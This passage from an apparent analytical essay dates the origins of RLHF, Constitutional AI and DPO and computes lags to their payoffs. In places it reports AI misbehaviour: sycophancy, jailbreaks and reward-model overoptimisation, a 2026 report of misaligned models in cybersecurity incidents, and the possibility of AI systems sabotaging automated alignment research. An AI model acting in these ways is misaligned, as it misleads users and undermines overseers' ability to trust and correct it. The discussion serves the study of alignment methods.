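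Multiples also require a choice between two meanings of "influence". A work may have passed its content on to later researchers, or it may have been necessary, meaning that the later technique would have come much later or not at all without it. If Merton is right, few papers are necessary. If the Paris paper had never appeared, another group might have had the idea soon afterwards. The criterion of earliest causal influence uses the first meaning, transmission, because historians can look for evidence of it in citations and acknowledgements, whereas judging necessity requires guessing what would have happened without the work. Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are poorly understood, because nobody knows how many researchers have to work on a problem to make a solution likely.

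Kuhn applied a causal test in his history of how chemists came to recognise oxygen. He set Scheele's work aside because it came out too late to affect anyone. A footnote directs readers to a study of a lost letter from Scheele to Lavoisier, and the study's author assesses Scheele's role differently. New evidence, such as a rediscovered letter, can change a date that is based on influence.

The documented chain for RLHF runs back from Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who acknowledged drawing on the Paris group's later papers. Those papers developed the 2011 framework, and the chain ends there because the 2011 paper did not cite TAMER. TAMER may still have influenced Christiano and colleagues, who knew of later work on it, but the case for that is much weaker than the case for the Paris group's influence.

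Citations are imperfect evidence. Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* describes what Merton called obliteration by incorporation, in which a field absorbs an idea so thoroughly that people stop citing whoever first formulated it. Merton also observed that published findings often go unnoticed until someone rediscovers them. A missing citation can therefore mean either that everyone knew the work or that no one did. Lambert and colleagues note that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour), although it is closely related to learning a reward model. They attribute this mainly to the engineering route by which researchers arrived at a stable version of RLHF. If they are right, inverse reinforcement learning resembles RLHF but is not one of its main ancestors.

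### What the inventors were trying to do

The works of 2008 and 2011 had practical aims: quick teaching by people who cannot program, control of robot swarms, and freedom from arbitrary numerical rewards. But in 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave as one reason for their work the concern that AI systems' objectives may not match people's values. On this evidence, the technique was first used for alignment in 2017.

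The criterion is more useful if it requires authors to say that they are worried about systems pursuing the wrong goals. If alignment just means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, the earlier groups could be said to have worked on it without using the word. A trainer who teaches an agent by approving and disapproving is doing that, and so is an expert who ranks robots because she cannot write down the goal. But this definition covers almost any method of instructing a machine, so it doesn't separate alignment research from the rest of computer science.

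In a 2014 blog post, Christiano proposed an agent that would take whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly, and he developed related proposals over the next two years. These posts did not report trained systems, so they don't change the date of first use, but they move the technique's origin to 2014 if a written proposal is enough.

The 2014 proposal is closer to TAMER than to InstructGPT in one respect. Like Knox and Stone's Tetris player, its agent relies on the person to think about long-term consequences. So an idea that began as a convenient way to train a game-playing agent reappeared six years later as a safety proposal. The resemblance doesn't show that Christiano took the idea from Knox and Stone, and it may be another case of independent discovery.

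Proposals of this kind go back further than 2014. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness and treat it as their reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might get just as much reward from a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's plan used expressions of happiness where RLHF uses deliberate judgements, so whether it counts as an ancestor of RLHF again depends on how much similarity the analyst requires.

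### Ever earlier ancestors

Each time an analyst drops a requirement, the origin moves back. If the system need not learn a model of human reward, RLHF begins with Cobot, the LambdaMOO agent that Isbell and colleagues described in 2001. If it only has to turn comparisons into scores, RLHF begins in 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that InstructGPT's reward model uses. The lag to 2022 is 21 years from Cobot and 70 years from the Bradley-Terry formula.

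Some critics of RLHF date its origin further back. They see a person rewarding a machine as a very old idea, no different from an animal trainer using food, and the term "reinforcement" did come into computing from psychology. Their opponents answer that a reward learned from human feedback can be optimised further than earlier reward functions before it produces unintended results. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because the critics are dating the idea of human reward while their opponents are describing how well the later version performs. The critics accept that applying the idea to the largest modern systems took real engineering.

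Counting a technique's intellectual history moves its origin back even further. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls modern RLHF a convergence of three areas: the study of preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and deep learning. He traces the study of preferences back through Frank Ramsey's work on probability, published in 1931, and Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or evil by its probability. The assumption that people have preferences goes back to Aristotle. Dating RLHF from 1662 would give it a lag of 360 years.

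Lambert's timeline separates the continuous development of particular technologies from motivations and conceptual links. It includes the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662) as part of the history of ideas about choice, not as the invention of RLHF. Readers can misdate a technique if they take the history of everything that contributed to it for the history of the technique itself.

The test for conception rules out most of these ancestors. A skilled statistician who read Bradley and Terry in 1952 would still have had to invent a great deal to build RLHF. Even the term "reinforcement learning" arrived only in the 1960s, according to Lambert and colleagues. Causal influence alone would not exclude Bradley and Terry, because their formula did reach the makers of InstructGPT, so the causal criterion also requires the work to contain the core idea. Without that condition, the origin of any computer technique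 would be the earliest mathematics its programmers used.

Cobot is harder to classify because it combined human reward with reinforcement learning, ran among real users, and lacked only the learned reward model. Requiring that model makes sense when the subject is the cost of safety, because the model accounts for most of the human labour that RLHF saves. A historian of human–computer interaction might care much more that people were training a program by rewarding it, and could reasonably start with Cobot.

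### Whether the choice is arbitrary

With small changes to the definitions, an analyst can justify a start date of 2001, 2008, 2011, 2014, 2017 or 2019, so the choice may seem to be a matter of taste. Kuhn thought that dating a discovery precisely was arbitrary even for something as well defined as oxygen.

The reason for dating a technique usually makes one criterion more suitable than the others. A funder considering a concept that exists only on paper needs to know how long such concepts took in the past, and so should count from the first statement. A laboratory that already has every part working on toy problems should count from the first full combination. Someone judging what money for alignment research has produced should count from the first alignment use, because that money didn't fund the work on Tetris agents or robot swarms. Someone who wants to know whether a particular grant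 made a difference has to address the question of necessity, however hard it is to answer.

Patent law shows how much a date can depend on its purpose. Under the old American rules, an inventor who finished an invention but did not take steps to make it public within a reasonable time could lose priority to someone who invented it later. The law then treated the first inventor as the later one, which is historically false but makes sense in a system meant to reward people for disclosing their inventions. In March 2013 the United States switched to a rule based on who files first, which can reverse the priority of two inventors without any change in what either did. These dates are conventions, but an examiner who knows which convention applies cannot choose the date freely.

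Even after choosing a criterion, an analyst still has to decide which parts of the technique are essential. For RLHF, the first statement dates from 2008 or 2011, depending on whether comparisons belong to the core idea. The causal chain ends in 2011, or in 2012 if one takes the 2017 acknowledgement literally. The full combination dates from 2017 or 2019. The dates under each of these criteria differ by one to three years, about the range Kuhn allowed for the discovery of oxygen. The date of the first working demonstration varies much more, from 2008 if any human feedback counts to as late as 2017 if people must supply comparisons. An analyst who relies on that criterion should say which version she means before calculating a lag, or she may choose the version that gives the lag she expected.

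The same criterion must also apply to the new idea being forecast. A lag counted from 2008 describes an idea at TAMER's stage, with a simple model, one game and nine trainers. It is a poor guide to a method published in 2026 that already combines all its parts in a large neural network, because that method resembles the 2017 paper and probably has an earlier precursor of its own. Counting RLHF from its earliest precursor and the new method from its latest paper would make the new method look further from use than it is.

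## How the RLHF lag changes with the dates chosen

To calculate lags from these start dates, an analyst needs a payoff date and the month of each start date. Knox and Stone published TAMER in August 2008, the Paris and German groups presented their papers in September 2011, and Christiano and colleagues released theirs in June 2017. The payoff date is harder to fix because three OpenAI results between 2020 and 2022 could each count as the first payoff from RLHF.

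### September 2020: summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts there often add a short summary, which gave the team examples to train on and a baseline to beat. Contractors compared almost 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team used their choices for RLHF, with the same kind of penalty for drift that InstructGPT later used.

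People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. After the team corrected for length, people still preferred its 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 percent of the time, down about 5 points.

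Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and contractors spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Because of this expense, the team could not collect an equally large set of carefully written summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that learning from comparisons beat imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that it would have beaten imitating carefully written ones.

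Stiennon and colleagues also trained several models against an early version of the reward model, some much harder than others. People judged the summaries to be better after light training. With harder training, people's ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

September 2020 is a payoff date if a laboratory result on one real language task is enough. It is a weak payoff date for safety because the method had little harm to reduce. Worries about misaligned AI partly motivated the team, but they described a summariser's invented facts as fairly low-risk and easy to spot.

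### January 2022: InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's API, the service through which customers' programs send prompts to its models. It called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Jan Leike illustrated the change in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

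Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all built like GPT-3, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of size. The reward model always had 6 billion parameters, because this saved compute and a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable in training. Contractors then judged responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

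In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the full GPT-3. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, with or without these examples. Prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed. The results also didn't depend on the original contractors' tastes, since a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

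The results on safety were more uneven. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On a test of common falsehoods, they gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and they were no less biased. OpenAI also found no significant improvement in how often the models produced sexual or violent content or encouraged abuse, though both InstructGPT and GPT-3 rarely did so.

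The compute figures are the closest thing in the history of RLHF to a measurement of the resources safety requires. Training the largest model to imitate written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, while the final version, trained with reinforcement learning, took 60, about twelve times as much. Both amounts were small compared with GPT-3's original training.

But that is an expense, and only a saving counts as a payoff. The best evidence of a saving is that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3. That evidence doesn't clearly extend to safety, because the same model was the exception to the improvement in truthfulness. It did slightly worse on the test of falsehoods than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

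Choosing a date is also difficult because customers did not receive the models in the paper. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that the deployed models had learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method. Its later index of models described the method as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated responses written by people and model responses that contractors had given the top score. Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, gave much the same description of a later model in the series, text-davinci-002, in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* It called only that model's successor, text-davinci-003, a true RLHF model.

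The January product was therefore trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning, although some of the responses it imitated may have come from models trained with RLHF. Few people outside OpenAI noticed, and some spent months attributing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF before they learned how OpenAI had trained it.

January 2022 remains a reasonable payoff date for an analyst who counts published evidence, since the announcement reported that contractors preferred the small InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3. An analyst who requires RLHF itself to be in the product would set the payoff date ten months later.

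### November 2022: ChatGPT

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in the same week, as VentureBeat reported at the time. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates the chatbot's release to 30 November 2022.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT with InstructGPT's methods and added conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Trainers then rated alternative responses, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. The underlying model, from the newer GPT-3.5 series, had finished its original training in early 2022.

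OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT that could reject inappropriate requests. Ouyang and colleagues had let their models comply with harmful requests and left refusal for later work. If the safety burden in question is preventing misuse, ChatGPT is the strongest of the three candidates for the payoff.

ChatGPT's launch is the hardest date to interpret. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, but that figure doesn't show how much of the demand was due to RLHF. Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a better underlying model than the GPT-3 of 2020, was trained on dialogue, had a chat window and was free to use. InstructGPT's experiments kept the model's architecture fixed while changing the training, but ChatGPT's popularity doesn't allow that comparison.

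### Nine possible lags

Three start dates and three payoff dates give nine lags, in years:

| Start date | To September 2020 | To January 2022 | To November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| September 2011 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| June 2017 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Moving the start date from 2008 to 2017 takes 8.8 years off the lag, whichever payoff date the analyst uses. Moving the payoff date from the earliest to the latest adds 2.2 years. The choice of start date therefore changes the lag about four times as much, so an analyst with limited time should spend most of it on the start date.

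However, the choice of payoff date changes the lag by a larger proportion when the start date is later. Choosing ChatGPT over the summaries as the payoff lengthens the lag by 18 percent if RLHF began in 2008, but by 67 percent if it began with Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

The longest lag in the table is more than four times the shortest, and neither depends on a factual error. An analyst can argue that new ideas pay off quickly by counting from the 2017 paper to the summaries, or that they take a generation of researchers by counting from TAMER to ChatGPT.

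### Waiting and development

For much of the 13-year lag, researchers could not have built InstructGPT because parts of the technique did not exist yet, so the lag does not represent 13 years of work. It can help to divide the lag into *waiting*, which runs from the start date until the last missing part exists, and *development*, which runs from then until the payoff.

Suppose the missing part was a language model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI published in mid-2020. Taking June 2020 as the date and January 2022 as the payoff, the lags divide like this:

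| Start date | Waiting | Development | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 11 years 10 months | 1 year 7 months | 13 years 5 months |
| September 2011 | 8 years 9 months | 1 year 7 months | 10 years 4 months |
| June 2017 | 3 years | 1 year 7 months | 4 years 7 months |

Development took about 1.6 years whichever origin date is used, because the choice of date changes only the wait before development began. A funder might therefore expect an idea published in 2026 to take something like 1.6 years if every part of it already exists. If the idea needs a kind of model that nobody has built, she has to estimate when that model will arrive, which RLHF's history can't help her do.

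The division makes the choice of payoff date matter a great deal. Development took 2 years and 5 months if it ended with ChatGPT, but three months if it ended with the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. Three months is hard to believe for a project that needed thousands of hours of labelling and revised its procedures along the way. Stiennon and colleagues worked at OpenAI and used smaller models of the GPT-3 type, so they had probably begun before the public heard of GPT-3.

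That example shows a more general weakness, because development starts before the last part is available. Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI applied RLHF to language models, learned how to collect usable comparisons and settled on the penalty for drift. All of this work appears in the table as waiting. A team that had done nothing until June 2020 would almost certainly have needed more than 1.6 years, so the figure describes how quickly a prepared team can finish.

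### Which part was missing

The 1.6 years also rests on the assumption that RLHF was waiting for GPT-3, and the evidence for that is mixed.

It isn't obvious that anyone had to wait for a very large model to show the benefit of RLHF. With RLHF, a model of 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, wrote summaries that beat the posters' own, and contractors preferred an InstructGPT model of the same size to GPT-3.

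OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* describes an earlier experiment, from 2019, in which Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The model learned to continue a text in a given style from only 5,000 human labels. Summarisation took 60,000 and went wrong. The researchers had asked contractors only to make sure that summaries were accurate. The contractors preferred sentences copied whole from the original, and the model learned to copy.

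A year later, Stiennon and colleagues succeeded at summarisation with models between about 1.7 and 9 times as large. They also changed the labelling by writing detailed instructions for contractors, answering their questions in a shared chat room, giving them regular feedback and checking how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. Because the team changed both the models and the labelling, we can't tell from their success which of the two had been missing.

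In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percent, and doubling the amount of data raised it by about 1.1 percent. Going from 774 million parameters to 6.7 billion is a little over three doublings, so size alone would add roughly 5 to 6 percent. But if contractors reward copying, a more accurate reward model will only reinforce copying more reliably, so careful labelling looks like the more important change, at least for summarisation.

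If so, the time before researchers began labelling carefully is better described as development than as waiting. They could have done it in 2019, because careful labelling did not have to be invented and did not need faster computers.

There is also good evidence that larger models mattered. Summarising a short post is a narrower task than the work of a commercial assistant, which has to write stories, answer questions and explain code. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger model did clearly better than their smaller one. Christiano, who led the summarisation team, later wrote that the underlying models were the main reason earlier chatbots had failed. He had also expected more elaborate relatives of RLHF, in which AI systems debate each other or break a question into parts, to start working on models of moderate size. They needed much larger models, and he put his error at about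 two orders of magnitude.

Other candidates for the missing part give different development times. If it was the combination with deep networks, development took 4 years and 7 months, from June 2017 to January 2022. If it was a language model of useful quality, one existed by the GPT-2 experiment of September 2019, which was at most 2 years and 4 months before January 2022. If it was real customer requests, which OpenAI began collecting through an early InstructGPT model in January 2021, development took one year.

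So development lasted between one year and 4.6 years, a range proportionally as wide as the one in the table of nine lags. Dividing the lag means judging which missing parts delayed the idea instead of when it began, and this is no easier for a technique that has already succeeded. It is still more useful to ask which parts are missing when assessing a new idea, because a funder can often find out which ones exist today.

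### Whether RLHF made systems safer or only more useful

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that RLHF paid off by reducing what developers must give up for safety. People who work on alignment disagree about whether it did, and Christiano's 2023 defence of his own work prompted them to set out the main positions.

He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate what it does and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might act against its overseers before they could react. But he thought much of the earlier alignment research had tackled problems that RLHF already solves instead of the ways it fails. He did not claim that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

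His critics replied that RLHF had mainly turned language models into products. One attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. On this view, RLHF made safety more urgent, and any saving for an individual developer has to be weighed against that added urgency.

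Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed general-purpose AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while his critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had a way to measure the delay, but their estimates were closer than the tone of the disagreement suggested.

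The main question is how much RLHF adds to imitation, and there is some evidence on this. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 73 percent of the time over those of a model of the same size that had only imitated written examples, which is a clear advantage. But unlike the deployed models, that imitation model had not also learned from highly rated model responses. Christiano's impression from comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 was that the difference was real but modest.

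The critic's best example was the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT. He took it to show what happens without RLHF. But an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and others in the discussion blamed poor training data. Someone else suggested that the two methods differ little in how often they produce good responses and more in how well they prevent bad ones. If so, average preference scores understate what RLHF does for safety. The suggestion is plausible, though the person who made it called it fairly uninformed.

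Christiano's defence implies that 2022 is too early a date for RLHF's payoff. If imitation worked nearly as well then, RLHF did little to speed up the industry, but it also saved developers little. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, which would put the payoff later. His critics' position fits November 2022 much better, provided that the payoff is commercial. An analyst who accepts the defence therefore can't consistently date a safety payoff to 2022.

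The objection to his work that Christiano found most compelling is that most of the follow-up research did not work well until models improved beyond GPT-3, so he and others could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. The distinction between waiting and development therefore matters for choosing what to work on whenever a new idea needs a more capable model.

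More recent evidence shows that RLHF left much undone. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) still treated sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks as failures that needed fixing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, which is an especially natural failure for a system that learns from people's approval.

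Anthropic reported a more serious case in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models, and suspected that this was due to better training.

These failures make it hard to say that RLHF has made *acceptably safe* systems easier to build, as opposed to systems that behave better in ordinary use. They don't show that RLHF achieved nothing, because developers now combine it with many other kinds of training, and the models of 2026 can do far more dangerous things than InstructGPT could. But an analyst who requires acceptable safety has no payoff date. By late 2026 the lag had already passed 18 years from TAMER and 9 years from the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

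### Whether automated research could shorten development

People did the research behind all the lags above. AI systems have begun to do some alignment research, so past development times might be a poor guide to future ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this on ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. AI agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, looked at the scores and tried again. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

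For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method for the same benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the automated researchers would raise its score to 94 and the human researchers would raise it to 68.

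The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results, while the people had one attempt. It is therefore better evidence of the value of rapid iteration than of who has better ideas. However, giving the agents the people's ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, so a shortage of good ideas was probably not what limited them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents also outperformed human researchers on a different problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

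Iteration of this kind is a large part of development. Ouyang and colleagues thought that refining alignment techniques requires a clear feedback loop that shows what works and what does not. An agent that can run the same loop day and night might do months of this work in weeks.

Faster development can shorten only the part of a lag spent on development. If RLHF needed GPT-3, eliminating the 1.6 years of development that followed GPT-3 would have cut the lag ending in January 2022 by 12 percent counted from 2008, or by 35 percent counted from 2017. The rest was spent waiting for a better language model, which research on alignment methods would not have produced. Automation would have helped much more if development took the full 4.6 years after June 2017.

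The fellowship study also concerned failures that someone had already learned to measure. In RLHF's early work on summaries, the useful step was noticing that contractors' ratings rewarded the wrong thing, which the researchers did because they read the summaries and disagreed with the contractors. An automated researcher working to raise those ratings in 2019 would instead have found better and better ways to copy from the source text.

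*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a broader argument about undetected errors in automated alignment research, setting aside the possibilities that AI systems sabotage the research or find no solution. It argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no crisp standard of success, and that people find many of these hard to supervise. Automated work on them could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, and developers would wrongly believe that their system was safe. An analyst who took the apparent success as a payoff date would record a short lag for a method that had not paid off.

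The two papers are compatible, since one concerns failures with good benchmarks and the other concerns tasks without them. How far automation shortens development depends on which kind of problem dominates. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents initially had no good benchmark. Anthropic added tests aimed directly at the behaviour only after the incidents had happened. These tests include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and they give automated researchers something to optimise against.

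## The same ambiguity in three other alignment techniques

RLHF's lag to January 2022 is about three times as long when counted from 2008 rather than 2017. RLHF may be unusual, because several separate groups developed it over many years. Constitutional AI, direct preference optimisation and sparse autoencoders are a small test of whether other techniques have the same ambiguity. Researchers gave all three their present form in 2022 or 2023, and each has precursors that an analyst could take for its origin. All three are well known, so the test doesn't cover ideas that nobody adopted.

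Each technique can be dated from an older idea or formula behind it (the early date), a related method (the middle date), or a paper that set out the technique's present form (the late date).

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept most of RLHF but replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with a language model's. People guided the model's judgements with a "constitution", a short list of written principles.

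The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a language model to imitate the revised answers.

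The second stage works like RLHF, except that a language model compares the responses instead of a person. The newly trained model writes two responses to a prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. If it gives response A a probability of 70 percent and response B 30 percent, the reward model learns from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

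This saved much of the human labour. The language model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made 135,296 for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of both qualities. That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the human judgements came from a period when workers had often rewarded evasive answers. In the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question.

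The late start date is December 2022, when the paper appeared. The middle date is June 2022, when *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) described language models that OpenAI had trained to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques were meant to help human judges rather than replace them, and people looking for flaws found about 50 percent more with the models' help. Larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but small ones showed no improvement.

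For the early date, both groups cite 2018 proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI. One of these, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018), proposes that two AI agents argue over a question in short statements and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the only experiment, the agents competed to convince a judge, which was a program that saw just a few pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

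Anthropic released its first Claude models in March 2023 and has said that it trained Claude with Constitutional AI. If that release counts as the payoff, the lag is 4 years and 10 months measured from the debate paper, 9 months from the work on self-critique, and 3 months from the Constitutional AI paper. The longest lag is about 19 times the shortest.

The three-month figure gives a funder only weak evidence of how fast ideas pay off. The same company wrote the paper and released the product, so the interval depends largely on when it chose to release each. An analyst who counts the saving in human judgements as the payoff could even date the payoff to the paper itself, which would make the lag from the late start date zero.

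The earlier dates have a different weakness, in that neither work contains the whole technique. Debate shares a purpose with Constitutional AI but has no written principles, revision or reward model trained on an AI system's choices. Self-critique is closer, but Bai and colleagues found it was not essential. When they told large models to revise an answer without criticising it first, the results were almost as good, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The middle date therefore marks the origin of a step that a developer with a large enough model could omit with little loss.

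Bai and colleagues name other precursors, describing the methods of several earlier works, one from 2021, as very similar to their first stage. They also describe their whole approach as an extension of RLHF. A technique that extends another can be dated from any of the earlier technique's possible origins as well as its own, so an analyst who accepts this description could start the count with TAMER in August 2008, which gives a lag of 14 years and 7 months.

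As with RLHF, much of the time since 2018 was probably spent waiting for better language models. Saunders and colleagues found that refinement helped only with large models, and Bai and colleagues found that models got much better at identifying harmful responses as their general abilities improved. A team trying to build Constitutional AI in 2018 would have had no model suitable for judging responses.

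### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF, but differently. In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then has the language model write new responses for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

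They began with the usual aim of RLHF, to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. This problem has a known exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model, r is the score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the original model gives each a probability of 50 percent, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1. The best policy then chooses the first response 73 percent of the time. A real prompt has far too many possible responses to add up, so estimating Z(x) is very expensive and the formula is hard to use as it stands.

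Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Since both responses answer the same prompt, Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) − β · log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x))))

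and the reward model has dropped out. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of B, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A 80 percent of the time. The training program checks such predictions against people's actual choices, with the same logarithmic penalty that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, but it corrects the language model itself.

On the Reddit task from the 2020 summarisation work, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for standard RLHF. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to RLHF's 58 percent of the time. The models being compared had at most 6 billion parameters. In a dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues could not get an RLHF model from another source to beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they had started from, so they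 had no strong RLHF system for comparison. DPO's clearer advantage is that it is simpler. It still needs people's comparisons, but the developer trains fewer models and does not have to generate responses during training.

The late start date is May 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues published "Direct Preference Optimization". The middle date is September 2011, when the German group published its own method without a reward model. The early date is June 2007, when Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published a paper on robot control. Rafailov and colleagues credit their formula to a line of work that goes back to that paper.

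In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which it had trained with DPO and which anyone could download. If that is the payoff, the lag is 16 years and 6 months from the formula, 12 years and 3 months from the German paper, and 7 months from the DPO paper. The ratio of the longest lag to the shortest is 28. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, also used DPO and was more widely known. Using it as the payoff instead moves the date by only four months but reduces the ratio to 18, because the shortest lag grows from 7 months to 11.

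DPO's origin is unusually clear, although a ratio of 28 suggests otherwise. It began in May 2023 under every criterion set out earlier for identifying an origin. The 2007 formula did not involve people's preferences, and the German method had no penalty for drift and did not use the formula. A skilled researcher starting from either would still have had to invent the step of putting the rearranged formula into the Bradley–Terry model.

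An analyst who searched by title could still go wrong, because "direct" means different things in different titles. A July 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the German paper, has "direct policy search" in its title. Rafailov and colleagues cite it, but among methods that first estimate a scoring function and then optimise it, which is the procedure that DPO avoids.

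The early dates also wrongly suggest a long effort. Kaufmann and colleagues note that learning a policy directly from feedback was hardly practised for a long time before language models revived interest in it. DPO removes the reward model from RLHF, and few people needed to do that before RLHF became a common way of training language models. The 12 years after 2011 are therefore poor evidence that DPO was hard to invent.

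### Sparse autoencoders

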